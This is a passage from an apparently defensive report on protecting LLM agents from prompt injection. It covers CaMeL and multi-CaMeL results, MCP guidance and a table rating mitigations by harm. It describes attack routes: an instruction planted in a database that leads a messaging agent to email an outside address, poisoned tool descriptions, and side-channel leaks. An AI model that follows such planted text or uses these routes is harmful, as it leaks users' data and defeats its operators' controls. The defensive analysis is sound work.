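Narisetty and colleagues report results that CaMeL's developers obtained with OpenAI's o3 on AgentDojo. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. The agent with CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

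Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models. Most of those models were small, and weaker models are more likely to write a faulty program. A rival system, ROPE, allows a sensitive argument only if its value comes from the user, and it reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points in its main tests. Ma is lead author on both the ten-defence comparison and the ROPE paper, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

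The protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to fetch job applicants' details through a database agent and send a summary through a messaging agent. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The database and coordinating agents safely handled it as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model then added an email to an outside address.

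The booking company would have the same problem if its support agent wrote requests to its refund agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

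Other successors improve the policies and the interpreter. CaMeL checks one call at a time and has no general language for rules about a whole run, such as one the booking company might want to ensure that every customer who cancels eventually gets a confirmation. *CaMeLoT* (2026) addresses this limitation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses an interpreter with a mathematical proof of correctness and reports holes in CaMeL's defences. Its tests cover only AgentDojo's banking tasks, some of which required weaker protection.

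### What CaMeL cannot stop

CaMeL's guarantee depends on which text is labelled as trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into her own request, the privileged model receives it as trusted. Poisoned tools are a more serious gap for MCP. Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition allows the plan to depend on tool descriptions, which count as trusted information. A malicious server's tool description would reach the model that writes the program. The company has to review and fix the descriptions first, or limit the agent to servers the company runs.

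A policy can also permit too much or be missing. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without data policies, so their results cover only attacks that add or change steps. In the refund example, the same program without step 5 would send customer 318's details to the stranger. Someone has to write a policy for every sensitive tool and keep it up to date.

Even with correct policies, information can leak through what the program does. CaMeL's developers demonstrated such side channels. If a program opens an outside web page only when a customer has an unpaid booking, the site's owner learns from the request's arrival that the customer owes money, even though the request contains no private data.

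CaMeL also doesn't guarantee a truthful answer. A hotel review could mislead the quarantined model into recommending a bad hotel, and the reply would pass every check because it goes to the right person. If the policy allows a deletion, the interpreter will carry it out even when the privileged model planned it by mistake.

Designs like CaMeL have had less adversarial testing than filters. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, but none was of this type. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that confidence in such systems rested mostly on tests with fixed attacks, which had also made filters look strong. The adaptive tests of Progent and CaMeL so far are encouraging, but they used mostly small models and attackers with small budgets.

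### What official guidance leaves to companies

*Careful adoption*, which the NSA (2026) and its partners released on 30 April, gives the stricter advice. It says organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should consider simpler solutions, including dropping a low-value process. Taken literally, this would rule out the booking company's agent, which handles personal data and money. It would also rule out many existing agents, since the document says agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure.

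The NSA's own guidance on MCP, published in May, assumes that companies will connect agents to sensitive systems and explains how to do it more safely. Besides least privilege, sandboxes and outbound proxies, it recommends these steps:

| Recommendation | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|
| Use maintained MCP projects and an internal registry | Review the code and each later version |
| Group tools by the sensitivity of their data | Classify the data and stop tools from crossing groups |
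| Check every argument for format, range and context | Write the rules for each tool |
| Treat each tool's output as untrusted | Find or build a filter, though MCP-aware proxies are still immature |
| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | Agree on an extension with whoever runs the other end |
| Log every call with its arguments and the identities involved | Store and protect the logs, and read them |
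| Scan the network for unknown or open MCP servers | Decide who owns each one and whether to close it |

A signature shows that nobody altered a call on its way to the server. It doesn't help against a hijacked agent, whose harmful calls would carry a valid signature too.

The NSA quotes MCP's documentation as saying that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". The agency adds that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, so a client and server can't use it to agree that a session is read-only. MCP's July 2026 revision, which came after this guidance, still leaves the company to set the permissions behind each tool.

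Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that existing MCP defences concentrate on individual tools and leave gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply of servers. The gap in the host matters most for a hijacked agent, because the host chooses the tools, asks for approval and runs any fixed plan. A company that buys its host should ask the vendor which of these controls the host provides.

### The measures against each harm

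The ratings below are for an agent that has read planted text. They assume that the company has set up each measure correctly and reviewed its tool descriptions. They are judgements based on the mechanisms and cases above, not measured success rates. No measure is rated "prevents" for code execution or flooding.

| Measure | Deleting data | Sending data out | Exposing another user's data | Running code | Flooding |
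|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model and filters | Reduces: fewer planted orders work | Reduces: fewer planted orders work | Reduces: fewer planted orders work | Reduces: flaws in server code remain | Reduces: harmless-looking tasks can still loop |
| Human approval | Reduces: a person can refuse | Reduces: images load without a tool call | Reduces: staff may miss whose record it is | Reduces: many people approve dangerous commands | Reduces: the loop waits for an answer |
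| Read-only, narrow credentials | Prevents: the database refuses | Reduces: there is less to read | Reduces: other customers' rows may stay readable | Reduces: code finds weaker keys | Does not help: heavy queries only read |
| Fewer tools per task | Reduces: remaining tools may delete | Reduces: fewer ways out | Reduces: no free-form queries | Reduces: no shell, but other tools may have flaws | Reduces: fewer costly calls |
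| Rule of Two | Prevents: the attack lacks a necessary property | Prevents: the attack lacks a necessary property | Reduces: an answer may contain another user's data | Reduces: code may still run away from sensitive systems | Does not help: reading alone can cost money |
| Fixed plan | Reduces: text can change a planned target | Reduces: text can change a message's contents | Reduces: text can supply another booking number | Reduces: text can change a command's input | Reduces: a plan may contain a long loop |
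| CaMeL | Prevents: the plan and policy must both allow it | Reduces: side channels remain | Reduces: side channels remain | Reduces: flaws in tools remain | Reduces: a plan may contain a long loop |
| Outbound control | Does not help: deletion needs no outside connection | Reduces: permitted services can carry data | Does not help: the reply uses a permitted route | Reduces: code cannot contact new destinations | Reduces: protects sites that are not on the list |
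| Per-user tokens | Reduces: only one user's data are at risk | Reduces: only one user's data are at risk | Prevents: the database refuses other users' rows | Does not help: code runs under the server's account | Reduces: the company can limit each user |
| Sandbox | Reduces: protects local files only | Reduces: limits which files code can read | Does not help: the records are in a remote service | Reduces: code runs but reaches less | Does not help: permitted calls still cost money |
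| Rate and spending limits | Does not help: one call can delete everything | Reduces: slows bulk copying | Reduces: slows guessing of booking numbers | Does not help: one command is enough | Reduces: caps costs but may shut out customers |
| Separate backups | Reduces: restores data up to the last copy | Does not help: nobody can recall leaked data | Does not help: nobody can recall leaked data | Reduces: staff can rebuild damaged systems | Does not help: no data are missing |
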